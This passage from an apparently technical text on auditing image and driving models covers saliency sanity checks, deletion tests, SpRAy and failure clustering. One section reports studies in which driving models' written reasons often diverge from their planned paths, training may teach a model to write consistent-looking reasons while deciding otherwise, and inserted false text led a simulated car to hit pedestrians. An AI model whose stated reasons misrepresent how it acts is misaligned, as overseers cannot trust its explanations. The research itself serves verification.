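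They trained a sparse autoencoder on the lists of internal numbers that the planner computes for each path just before scoring it. This small network approximates each list $x$ as a combination $Dz$ of a few entries from a large dictionary $D$. The hope is that each entry stands for one concept that a person can name. To name an entry, they examined the scenes that activate it most strongly and traced it back to regions of the camera images. They also checked whether the dictionary captured the car's speed, acceleration and route command, and gave it a lower score if it mainly identified which recording a scene came from.

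To measure how much an entry matters, they replaced its value with its average over the dataset and recorded the change in each of the planner's scores. They then suppressed entries they had linked to faulty behaviour. Without retraining, the planners got better at avoiding collisions, staying within the drivable area and obeying traffic lights.

This is stronger evidence than a heatmap, because changing the entry changed the driving. It is evidence that the entry influences the planner, but it doesn't show that the entry's label is correct. An entry that people have labelled "red light" might also respond to brake lights, and suppressing it would affect how the planner responds to both. The autoencoder reproduces the planner's internal numbers only approximately, so anything it loses is also missing from the explanation.

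### Randomising the weights

Auditors cannot compare a heatmap with a known correct explanation, because producing one would require already knowing how the network decides. They can only check for properties that a correct explanation should have, such as changing when the model changes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. Heatmaps from plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer. But heatmaps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same while the upper layers became random. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines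 of objects, which an edge detector can do without any access to the model.

In the small network, replacing the output weights 1.5 and 1 with 0.2 and 2 changes the LRP scores from 4.5, 2.5 and 3 to 0.6, 2.2 and 6. The highest score moves from a to c, so LRP passes this check. But Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that in deep networks several methods, including some variants of LRP, produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the later layers. These LRP variants count only positive contributions, and the LRP rule above comes close to them when $\gamma$ is large.

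Binder and colleagues criticised the test itself in 2023. They showed that uninformative, noisy heatmaps easily score well, because noise never resembles the original heatmap. They also pointed out that randomising the upper layers leaves strongly active units in the lower layers unchanged. Those units will probably still contribute strongly to the output, so a correct heatmap should keep some of its old shape. The group includes developers of LRP, who have an interest in defending it, but both points hold for any method. The test is good at catching methods that ignore the model but poor at ranking the rest.

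### Deleting and inserting pixels

A deletion test checks a heatmap against the model's behaviour. The tester removes pixels in order, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. If the decision depended on the pixels with the highest scores, the output should fall quickly. In an insertion test, the tester starts with a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order, and the output should rise quickly.

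| Order of pixels | Output as pixels are deleted | Output as pixels are inserted |
|---|---|---|
| By LRP score (a, c, b) | 10, 5.5, 2.5, 0 | 0, 4.5, 7.5, 10 |
| By gradient (b, a, c) | 10, 7.5, 3, 0 | 0, 2.5, 7, 10 |

LRP always does best in this network because contributions add up. In real networks they interact, so the result is less predictable. Samek and colleagues ran deletion tests on two image classifiers with occlusion, Integrated Gradients and LRP. All three did much better than deleting pixels at random. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, whose structure makes it harder to pass the score back.

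Integrated Gradients produced the steepest initial fall in the score. After 10% of the pixels were deleted, a picture of a Greater Swiss mountain dog had lost most of its score but still looked almost intact to a person. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern the network used to recognise the dog. A tester who looked only at the first part of the curve would therefore have picked the wrong method for finding shortcuts.

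Deletion also produces images unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the image looks strange. Samek and colleagues reduced this problem by filling the gaps with plausible surroundings. In a street scene, though, this filling could redraw a deleted crossing stripe from its neighbours, making the stripes seem not to matter. Repeating the test with more than one kind of filling is safer.

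### Reasons that driving models write

Some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and the car's recent motion, write a reason in one or more plain sentences, and then output a path. A typical reason from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia, begins "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". Anyone can read this text, but it is another output of the model, and it explains the driving only if the path depends on the reason and the reason depends on the scene.

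Driving models do not even reliably plan the path that their written reasoning describes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) selected scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked which side its planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched what it had written in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's matched in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance.

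Some of these mismatches may come from the way the study measured direction. On a right-hand bend, a car that moves left within its lane still ends up to the right of where it started. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged Alpamayo 1.5's paths by hand in context. They first set aside 50 of 150 reasons as unreliable, mostly because the scene didn't support them. The path failed to match the reason in 26 of the other 100. The two studies also used different scenes, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but the true mismatch rate is probably closer to a quarter than a half.

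Mismatches are still a useful warning sign. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues also built monitors to detect mismatches while the car drives. The monitors worked better when given the path's position relative to the lanes, but still raised many false alarms.

### Does the path depend on the reason?

The reason a model writes can agree with the path it plans without either affecting the other. A pedestrian in the image might lead the model to write "slow down" and, through a separate computation in the network, to plan a slower path. To test for this, researchers replace the reason, keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes.

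Manalu and colleagues did this with four models. Any change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model (dataset) | Path ends on the written side | Shift when the reason gives a different decision | Shift when the reason is deleted | Shift when the cameras are blanked |
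|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 | 0.20 m | 0.45 m | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION (DriveLM) | too few scenes | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

The shifts are average distances between the old and new paths. AutoVLA's paths nearly always matched its reasons, yet removing the reasons moved the paths more than reversing their meaning did. Inserting a decision from a different DriveLM scene moved its path only about one centimetre more than inserting a paraphrase did. Alpamayo 1.5's paths often contradicted its reasons, but changing what the reasons meant moved the paths about a fifth as much as removing the camera input did. An assessor who checked only whether paths matched reasons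 would have wrongly trusted AutoVLA's reasons over Alpamayo 1.5's.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber found the same contrast in a simulator (*VLADriveBench*, 2026). They took a reason that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. It shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling its words into nonsense barely changed the result (81.4% of steps, by 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. ORION's path evidently responds to patterns in the text that are unrelated to its meaning. With Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, a false reason about a car ahead left the vehicle 20 metres behind its usual position after six seconds, and a reason to accelerate lengthened its planned path.

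In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained their own driving models and found that the planned paths mostly continued the car's existing motion and depended little on the written reasons. Swapping in a contradictory decision from another scene lowered the planning score only from 92.56 to 92.39, and a model trained without images or written reasons scored 92.92. But when the researchers withheld the text describing the car's own speed, past positions and route, the score of a model that still had images and reasons fell to 54.56. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's motion, the planned path turned the wrong way in every case they inspected, while the written reason still supported the correct turn.

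These scores come from open-loop tests, which score a planner on how closely it matches what the human driver did. In simulated driving, where the model's own path moved the car, the contradictory decision again made almost no difference (92.38 against 92.17). Withholding the motion and route text did less harm than in the open-loop tests, lowering the score to 79.19. But the other traffic didn't react to the car, so this test was still easier than driving on a real road.

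Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *CausalDriveBench*. Across 13 models, they found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between accuracy in planning and accuracy on questions about cause and effect in a scene. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. They also report that replacing Alpamayo 1.5's reasons left its path unchanged, but they tested only one scene, and the larger experiments gave a different result.

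### Do the reasons depend on the scene?

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasons never treated the missing object as present, but the new path didn't always match the new reason. Leaving out a removed object is also easier than describing a scene correctly. In the sample that Yu and colleagues labelled, 43 of 150 reasons made claims that the images didn't support. Reasons for lane changes were the least reliable of the common types, at 16 of 42.

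A model's written reason might still serve as an alarm if it changes when the images get worse. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 clips under eight kinds of sensor disturbance. The kinds that changed more of the written reasons also caused larger errors in the path, with a correlation of 0.99. This doesn't show that the reasons affect the path, since a severe disturbance would disrupt both. The test also compared each disturbed clip with a clean copy, which a car driving through real fog doesn't have.

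Developers can train models to write better reasons, but this makes the reasons harder to judge as evidence. For *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026), a person compared 200 pairs of responses from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a critic to check whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the other steps and the path, and rewarded a driving model when its reasoning passed. The trained model responded better to rare situations that the researchers had edited into images. But they point out that a model can write consistent reasons and compute its path some other way. After this training, consistency is weaker evidence of how the model chose its path,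 because the model may have learned only to write text that fits.

If a model acts on its written reasons, a wrong reason can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues placed obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 in the simulator and kept inserting the false reason that the road was clear. The car still stopped for a car blocking its lane, but it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four. Without the false text, it had always stopped. The simulated images were unlike the model's training data, which probably made it rely more on the text than it would on a real road. Even so, a verifier who finds that a model acts on its written reasons has to measure how often those reasons are wrong.

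## Grouping thousands of explanations by computer

An auditor who spends ten seconds on each heatmap needs about 28 hours to review 10,000, and a driving dataset can hold millions of images. More time would only partly solve the problem, because a shortcut shows up as a pattern that recurs across many heatmaps, and people easily miss it when its instances are hundreds of images apart. People also tend to look at the object they expect to matter. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect this is why the source tag on horse photographs in a popular dataset went unnoticed for almost a decade.

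Averaging the heatmaps of a class is quick, but it mixes different prediction strategies. If a model uses a shortcut on 5% of the images, the shortcut makes up only about 5% of the average. Clustering the heatmaps can keep the strategies separate. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a method for this, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), in the 2019 paper that described the horse classifier.

### How SpRAy works

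The auditor picks one class, such as "horse", and computes an LRP heatmap for every test image of that class. Because the images differ in shape, a program lays a 20 × 20 grid over each heatmap and adds up the scores in each cell, which turns every heatmap into a list of 400 numbers. Lapuschkin and colleagues got much the same results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.

The program then measures the distance between every pair of lists and links each heatmap to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k$ is about the logarithm of the number of heatmaps (six for 400 heatmaps). This gives a similarity graph, with

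$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } j \text{, or } j \text{ among those of } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number of links that heatmap $i$ has is its degree, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$. With the links in a matrix $W$ and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the program forms the normalised Laplacian:

$$L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2}\, W D^{-1/2}$$

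This matrix has a 1 in every diagonal position, $-1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. It is useful because its eigenvalues reveal how many separate groups the graph contains. For any list of numbers $v$, one per heatmap,

$$v^\top L_{\text{sym}}\, v = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left(\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{v_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side is never negative. It is zero only if $v_i/\sqrt{d_i}$ is the same for any two linked heatmaps, and therefore throughout each connected group. If the graph consists of $m$ connected groups with no links between them, each group can have its own value, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs exactly $m$ times.

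Real groups usually have a few stray links between them, which turn some of the zero eigenvalues into small positive numbers. The auditor sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and looks for the eigengap, a sudden jump from one to the next. A jump after the $m$-th eigenvalue suggests $m$ clusters. The eigenvectors of the $m$ smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap $m$ coordinates, and a standard clustering method such as k-means groups the heatmaps by these coordinates. For display, t-SNE draws a flat map that places similar heatmaps close together, so a person can pick out a cluster and open its images.

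### Six heatmaps worked by hand

Suppose there are six heatmaps. In the first three the high scores lie on a horse, and in the other three they lie on a tag in the corner. With $k = 2$, each heatmap links to the other two in its group and to nothing else, so every degree is 2. For each group of three, the Laplacian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

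Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives the zero vector, so 0 is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (1.5, −1.5, 0), so 1.5 is also an eigenvalue, and (1, 1, −2) is a second eigenvector for it. The two groups together have the eigenvalue 0 twice and 1.5 four times. The jump from 0 to 1.5 comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two clusters.

| | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | λ₄ | λ₅ | λ₆ |
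|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One stray link between them | 0 | 0.20 | 1.17 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.63 |

In the lower row, one horse heatmap also links to one tag heatmap. The second eigenvalue rises to 0.20, but by far the largest jump still comes after it. Its eigenvector is positive for the three horse heatmaps and negative for the three tag heatmaps, so its signs separate the two groups correctly.

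The example also shows that SpRAy can miss small groups. Every heatmap must link to $k$ others, so a group needs at least $k + 1$ members to be separate from the rest. With $k = 6$, if a shortcut affects only five images, their heatmaps will always link to others outside the group, and the eigenvalues may not reveal the shortcut.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises statistics of small edge patterns. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks horse images above the rest) of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the deep network.

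For the Fisher vector model, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth, and the researchers identified four strategies. The high scores lay on a horse and its rider in one cluster, and on wooden hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course in another. The other two clusters involved the source tag, one in portrait photographs and one in landscape photographs. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag near the bottom, all from one online collection of horse pictures.

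The deep network's heatmaps formed one cluster, and so did the photographs themselves. Clustering the photographs would therefore not have revealed the tag, which covers few pixels and stood out only in the heatmaps of the model that used it.

The researchers already knew about the tag from reading heatmaps, so this part of the study tested whether SpRAy could recover a known shortcut. SpRAy found the shortcut but split it into two clusters, probably because it compares heatmaps position by position, and resizing portrait and landscape photographs to the same grid puts the tag in different cells. This is a serious concern for driving because crossing stripes and brake lights can appear almost anywhere in a camera image. A single shortcut could therefore scatter over many small clusters or fail to form one at all.

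To confirm that the tag affected the answer, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they placed a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector model correctly found no horse, but it reported one after they pasted in the tag. These few edits show that the tag can decide the answer, but not how often it does. Across all the horse test images, the Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, which suggests that the effect was common.

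Such comparisons can mislead without heatmaps. For example, both models recognised horses more reliably in images with hurdles, which on its own would suggest that both relied on the hurdles. But the deep network's high scores lay on the horse, photographed head-on in mid-jump, and on the rider's knees. The images with hurdles happened to show the horse from an angle that made it easier for the network to recognise.

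### The padding that inspection had missed

The study's main discovery was about the deep network and aeroplanes. This network accepts only square images, so the researchers' software shrank each photograph and filled the empty space by repeating its border pixels. When the photograph shows a plane in flight, this padding usually adds plain blue bands above and below the picture. The researchers had looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with the padding. SpRAy then showed unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for "aeroplane", and one small cluster of heatmaps had high scores along the top and bottom edges.

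They tested the suspicion by making the images square in five other ways. On aeroplane images, all five lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, as expected if the network was responding to an empty border, and plain sky blue least. On images without aeroplanes, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score. The effect was stronger for landscape photographs, which need padding above and below, than for portrait ones, which need it at the sides.

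This is stronger evidence than the edited horse pictures, because it covers the whole test set and the results could easily have contradicted the suspicion. However, the network relied only partly on the shortcut and mainly on the planes themselves. Its average precision of 88% on aeroplanes did not indicate a problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at the sky might trigger many false alarms, but they did not test this.

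SpRAy also works on models that act over time. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to 931 moments from a game of Breakout played by a neural network. The heatmaps formed two or three clusters that matched phases of play, such as the late phase after the network had dug a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Clustering the raw frames produced many more groups. An auditor who clusters heatmaps from driving video can likewise expect some clusters to reflect stages of a journey rather than a shortcut the model has learned.

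### From 20 classes to 1,000

A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, has 1,000. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated this comparison with a score that ranks the classes by how distinctly their heatmaps separate into clusters. The program starts from the coordinates that the eigenvectors give each heatmap, and sorts the heatmaps into clusters several times, with a different number of clusters each time. For each of these clusterings it compares the scatter within clusters, $S_w$, with the scatter between their centres, $S_b$:

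$$S_w = \sum_{k}\sum_{x \in C_k} (x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S_b = \sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $C_k$ and $\mu$ is the centre of all the heatmaps. Separability is high if the centres are far apart and each cluster is tight. The class's score, $\tau$, is the average separability over all the clusterings.

To see whether $\tau$ finds shortcuts, Anders and colleagues inspected by hand the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a likely shortcut. In the other two samples, the score was little better than guessing, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had suspicious patterns. An auditor can therefore use $\tau$ to decide which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

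An experiment with planted shortcuts led to the same conclusion. For each digit from 0 to 9, the researchers coloured a fifth of that digit's images in a set of handwritten digits and trained a separate model on the result. The heatmaps separated clearly for six of the ten models. Five of those six got fewer than 30% of digits right when every test image was coloured, so they had learned the shortcut. The model for the digit 8 also tended to mistake coloured digits for an 8, but the separability of its heatmaps was close to zero.

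The most distinct cluster in a class is not always a shortcut. In ImageNet's "laptop" class it probably was, because it consisted of near-copies of one rendered picture. But in the "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct clusters showed valid examples, and the third showed a likely shortcut, men's bare upper bodies. That class separated best when Anders and colleagues clustered LRP scores from an internal layer of the network rather than from the pixels. Internal layers' responses depend less on a pattern's exact position, so they may suit street scenes better too.

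### Clustering only the failures

Engineers at car suppliers often start with images that their model got wrong and want to know why it failed on each. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes HUDD, a method for this developed with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensing systems for car interiors. HUDD clusters only the images that the model got wrong.

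It uses LRP scores for the units of internal layers. A single layer can have more than 43,000 of them. Each failure starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. It stops at the number of clusters beyond which further splitting would bring little benefit. To choose among layers, it computes

$$\text{WICD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{|C_j|}{|C|}\,\text{ICD}_j$$

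where $K$ is the number of clusters, $\text{ICD}_j$ is the average distance between two heatmaps in cluster $j$, and $|C_j|/|C|$ is that cluster's share of the failures. The layer with the lowest value has the tightest clusters. This stage took between 40 minutes and 14 hours for each model.

HUDD needs access to the model's internals, which a carmaker that buys a finished model may not have. The same research group therefore developed SAFE and tested it on the same six models (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022, *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*). SAFE passes each failing image through a separate network already trained on ImageNet. This network describes the image with 512 numbers, which principal component analysis reduces to 256. A density-based algorithm called DBSCAN then groups the images. An image is a core point if at least a minimum number of others lie within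 a set distance of it. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, which can have any shape. DBSCAN labels isolated images as noise and leaves them out. A rare failure can be the most dangerous one, so someone should look at these images individually.

SAFE groups failures that another network represents similarly, without using explanations. Its clusters therefore describe the conditions in which the model fails, but not what the model's decisions depended on.

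| Model's task | Images | Test accuracy | Failures | HUDD clusters | SAFE clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Simulated | 95.95% | 5,371 | 16 | 25 |
| Eyes open or closed | Simulated | 88.03% | 506 | 14 | 26 |
| Head pose | Simulated | 44.07% | 1,580 | 17 | 24 |
| Positions of facial landmarks | Simulated | 44.99% | 1,554 | 71 | 64 |
| Traffic signs | Real | 81.65% | 2,317 | 20 | 9 |
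| Eyeglasses | Real | 84.12% | 838 | 14 | 2 |

Attaoui and colleagues retrained most of the models ten times, so the SAFE column gives medians for all but the landmark model. An engineer who looks at five images from each HUDD cluster sees between 1.5% and 23% of the failures. Most of these models process images of the driver, and only the traffic sign model processes images of the road. The landmark model is still relevant to planners because it outputs positions rather than labels. Fahmy and colleagues handled these outputs by explaining only the landmark that the model had misplaced most, and a similar approach might work for the worst point on a planned path.

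### Do the clusters correspond to causes?

Simulated images allow an objective check of whether the failures in a cluster share a cause, because the simulator records the settings behind each image, such as the gaze angle or the direction of the light. If they do, at least one setting should vary much less within the cluster than across all the failures. In every cluster that HUDD produced for gaze and for head pose, the variance of at least one setting was at least 50% lower. The same was true of 96% of the landmark clusters, but only 57% of those for open and closed eyes.

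That threshold is lenient, because in a cluster of 15 images, one of a dozen settings can easily vary less by chance. A 90% reduction is much harder to explain by chance, and SAFE's clusters reached it more often than HUDD's. For open and closed eyes, all of SAFE's clusters did, compared with 29% of HUDD's. Part of this advantage probably comes from SAFE having more clusters for that model, since smaller clusters tend to be more uniform. For the other three simulated tasks, the gap was between five and eight percentage points.

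The researchers also listed settings where they expected trouble, such as a gaze angle on the border between two labels, and checked how many had a matching cluster.

| Model's task | Expected trouble spots with a HUDD cluster | Expected trouble spots with a SAFE cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 71% | 92% |
| Eyes open or closed | 50% | 64% |
| Head pose | 60% | 80% |

This check only covers causes that somebody had thought of. In two of HUDD's head pose clusters, the faces had visible white teeth, which were not on the list and never appeared in the training images. Clusters can also reveal problems that more images cannot solve. One of HUDD's gaze clusters consisted of eyes looking straight ahead. The researchers had listed this as a possible cause of errors, but the model had no label for it, so retraining with the existing labels could not have fixed the problem.

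### Retraining on images that resemble the failures

Both methods also use the clusters to choose new training images. Engineers gather a large pool of unlabelled images, and the program picks those closest to the failure clusters. People label only these and retrain the model on the old and new images. For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues labelled the same number of randomly chosen images and retrained the model either on all of them or only on those it got wrong. The table shows the better of these two baselines.

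| Model's task | Accuracy before | Random choice | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Eyes open or closed | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Positions of facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

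Most of the improvement came from having more training images. HUDD raised head pose accuracy by 24 percentage points, but choosing images at random raised it by almost 23. Across the six models, HUDD's clusters improved accuracy by 0.3 to 2.1 points more than random choice did, and SAFE's by 0.5 to 5.3 points more. SAFE's lead over HUDD was statistically significant for every model except the eyeglasses one.

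Even these margins may overstate the programs' advantage over random choice. Unlike random choice, the programs picked new images that resembled failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set. A fairer comparison would use fresh test images that played no part in the selection. An assessor should ask for such a test before accepting that a retrained model has improved.

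HUDD and SAFE are two of many possible combinations of image description, data reduction and clustering algorithm. *DNN Explanation for Safety Analysis* (2023), by the same group, compared 99 such pipelines, some using heatmaps and some using features from ready-made networks. Like SAFE, the best one combined features from a ready-made network with DBSCAN, but it reduced the data with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring images together. Almost all the images in each cluster came from a single failure scenario, even when that scenario was rare. An engineer may therefore not need heatmaps to sort known failures.

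### Failures or all decisions?

Clustering failures shows an engineer conditions in which the model goes wrong, and every cluster contains errors that need attention. SpRAy clusters all decisions, so a person also has to read many harmless clusters. But methods like HUDD and SAFE need many failures to work with. The six models each had at least 506 failures in testing, whereas Austin's school district counted 24 illegal school bus passes by Waymo cars, few enough for investigators to study one at a time.

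A shortcut can also cause failures that have nothing visible in common. If the Fisher vector model misses a horse because the photograph has no tag, the photograph looks like any other photograph of a horse. The evidence of the shortcut is in the heatmaps of the tagged horses, which HUDD and SAFE leave out because the model classifies those images correctly.

The invented stripe detector shows when each approach works. It failed on 100 of its 2,000 test images, half showing pedestrians away from any stripes and half showing stripes with no pedestrian. Clustering those failures would probably separate the two kinds, and an engineer who saw them side by side might well guess the cause. If the camera car had filmed pedestrians only at crossings and had never filmed an empty crossing, the detector would have scored 100%, and HUDD and SAFE would have had no failures to cluster.

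SpRAy could still expose the shortcut, because the high scores in every pedestrian image would lie on the paint. But those heatmaps might all form a single cluster, with no eigengap and a low $\tau$, so an auditor who inspected only the classes with several distinct clusters would miss the shortcut.

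## Reading the clusters by hand

SpRAy groups similar heatmaps but does not explain what makes them similar. In manual cluster analysis, an auditor has to pick out the clusters that matter, identify what their images share, and judge whether that is a valid basis for the model's decision. The auditor often also redraws the clusters, because SpRAy's groups may not match the strategies the model uses.

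The person first chooses which layer of the network to take the relevance scores from, and sets options such as the number of eigenvectors. They also choose a projection, such as t-SNE or UMAP, to draw a flat map with one dot per image. Every combination of layer, settings and projection gives a different map of the same images. They compare several maps, draw a boundary around dots that seem to belong together, and look at the images inside it.

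### The horse tag in ViRelAy

ViRelAy, an open-source web application, lets a person do most of this with a mouse. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes it along with two companion programs, Zennit and CoRelAy. Zennit computes the heatmaps, and CoRelAy runs the clustering. CoRelAy also keeps its intermediate results, so an auditor who changes one setting doesn't have to recompute everything.

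The middle of the ViRelAy screen shows the map for one class, with each automatic cluster in its own colour. The user can switch between classes, clusterings and projections from menus, and a small plot beside the map shows the eigenvalues. When the user drags the mouse around some dots, their images appear at the bottom. The user can view them as plain images, heatmaps, or heatmaps over a grey copy of the image. A button saves the whole view as a file or a link, so a second inspector can open the same selection and check it.

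ViRelAy's user guide, *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, examines the Fisher vector model that recognised horses by a source tag. The k-means clusters were uninformative, so the guide ignores their colours and uses the shape of the t-SNE map. The dots for "bird" formed one even mass, while "horse" had several small clusters away from the main one. The photographs in one tear-shaped cluster all had a copyright notice at the bottom. Heatmaps laid over them showed high scores on the notices. The horses had almost no positive scores, and some had negative ones.

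The other small clusters had the same fault, each with a different version of the notice. The software could not report that these were all one shortcut, so a person had to recognise it.

The guide treats the even map for "bird" as a sign that the model had learned a robust strategy, but a shortcut used on every image would also give an even map. An auditor should therefore open images from the main mass of dots as well as the small clusters.

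### Naming the feature and judging it

A good name for a cluster describes something that most of its images contain, that the high scores fall on, and that is less common in the rest of the class. The last condition is easy to forget to check. Suppose a cluster from the invented stripe detector contains forty pedestrian images, all taken in daylight on dry roads with crossing stripes. The heatmaps rule out the daylight, because the high scores are on the road, but they may be too coarse to separate the stripes from the dry tarmac. If the images outside the cluster also show dry tarmac, and the tarmac has low scores in those images, the stripes are the better explanation.

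Judging whether the feature is valid requires knowledge of the task. One dataset that Delzer and Bender used contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a model must classify as early-stage or growing. Growing follicles are usually larger, but the correct criterion is the number of cell layers around them. Someone with no training in biology could correctly recognise a cluster of large follicles but wrongly approve size as a valid feature.

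In driving, whether a feature is valid depends on what it is used for. Crossing stripes are a good reason for a planner to slow the car, but a poor reason for a detector to report a pedestrian. The auditor therefore has to judge each cluster against the requirement for the component being audited.

Even specialists could sometimes disagree. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 990 brain scans from patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from healthy people. Erasing the skull from the scans before training, a common step, raised the average accuracy from 71% to 82%. After this step, the high scores lay mostly along the outline of the brain. Networks given only black-and-white shapes, without the texture of the tissue, did almost as well (78% to 82%).

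Tinauer and colleagues conclude that erasing the skull creates an artificial edge and that the networks use it as a shortcut. But the brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and its outline reflects its size and shape, so a radiologist could reasonably defend a model that relied on the outline. Identifying the feature was easier here than judging whether the networks should use it, and the researchers had suspected the skull removal before they computed any heatmaps.

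### Five datasets with known confounders

The main evidence on how well manual cluster analysis works comes from a reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender. They worked with five two-class image datasets, each with a known confounder that a model was likely to use.

| Dataset | What the model has to tell apart | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark and bright squares | Brightness of the background |
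| CelebA Smiling | Unsmiling and smiling faces | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | People without and with blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases | Colour cast from each hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Early and growing follicles | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, each with 1,000 images for training and validation. In the symmetric version, 98% of the first class lacked the confounder and 98% of the second class had it. This gave two large groups of 490 images and two minority groups of ten. In the asymmetric version, half of the first class had the confounder but only 2% of the second class did, so the only minority group had ten images. Follicles kept its natural mixture, with larger minority groups.

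They then trained a small network, ResNet-18, on each version, and the networks learned the shortcuts. The network trained on symmetric Squares classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. On a test set with equal groups, its accuracy was 51.1%, hardly better than guessing, and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%.

Delzer and Bender wanted to label every training and validation image by whether the confounder was present, because several repair methods need such labels. They computed relevance scores with concept relevance propagation and tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of condensing the scores. They also ran four automatic clustering methods: k-means, DBSCAN, its variant HDBSCAN, and a method that repeatedly merges the closest clusters. Finally, they looked at the t-SNE and UMAP maps in ViRelAy and drew the cluster boundaries by hand.

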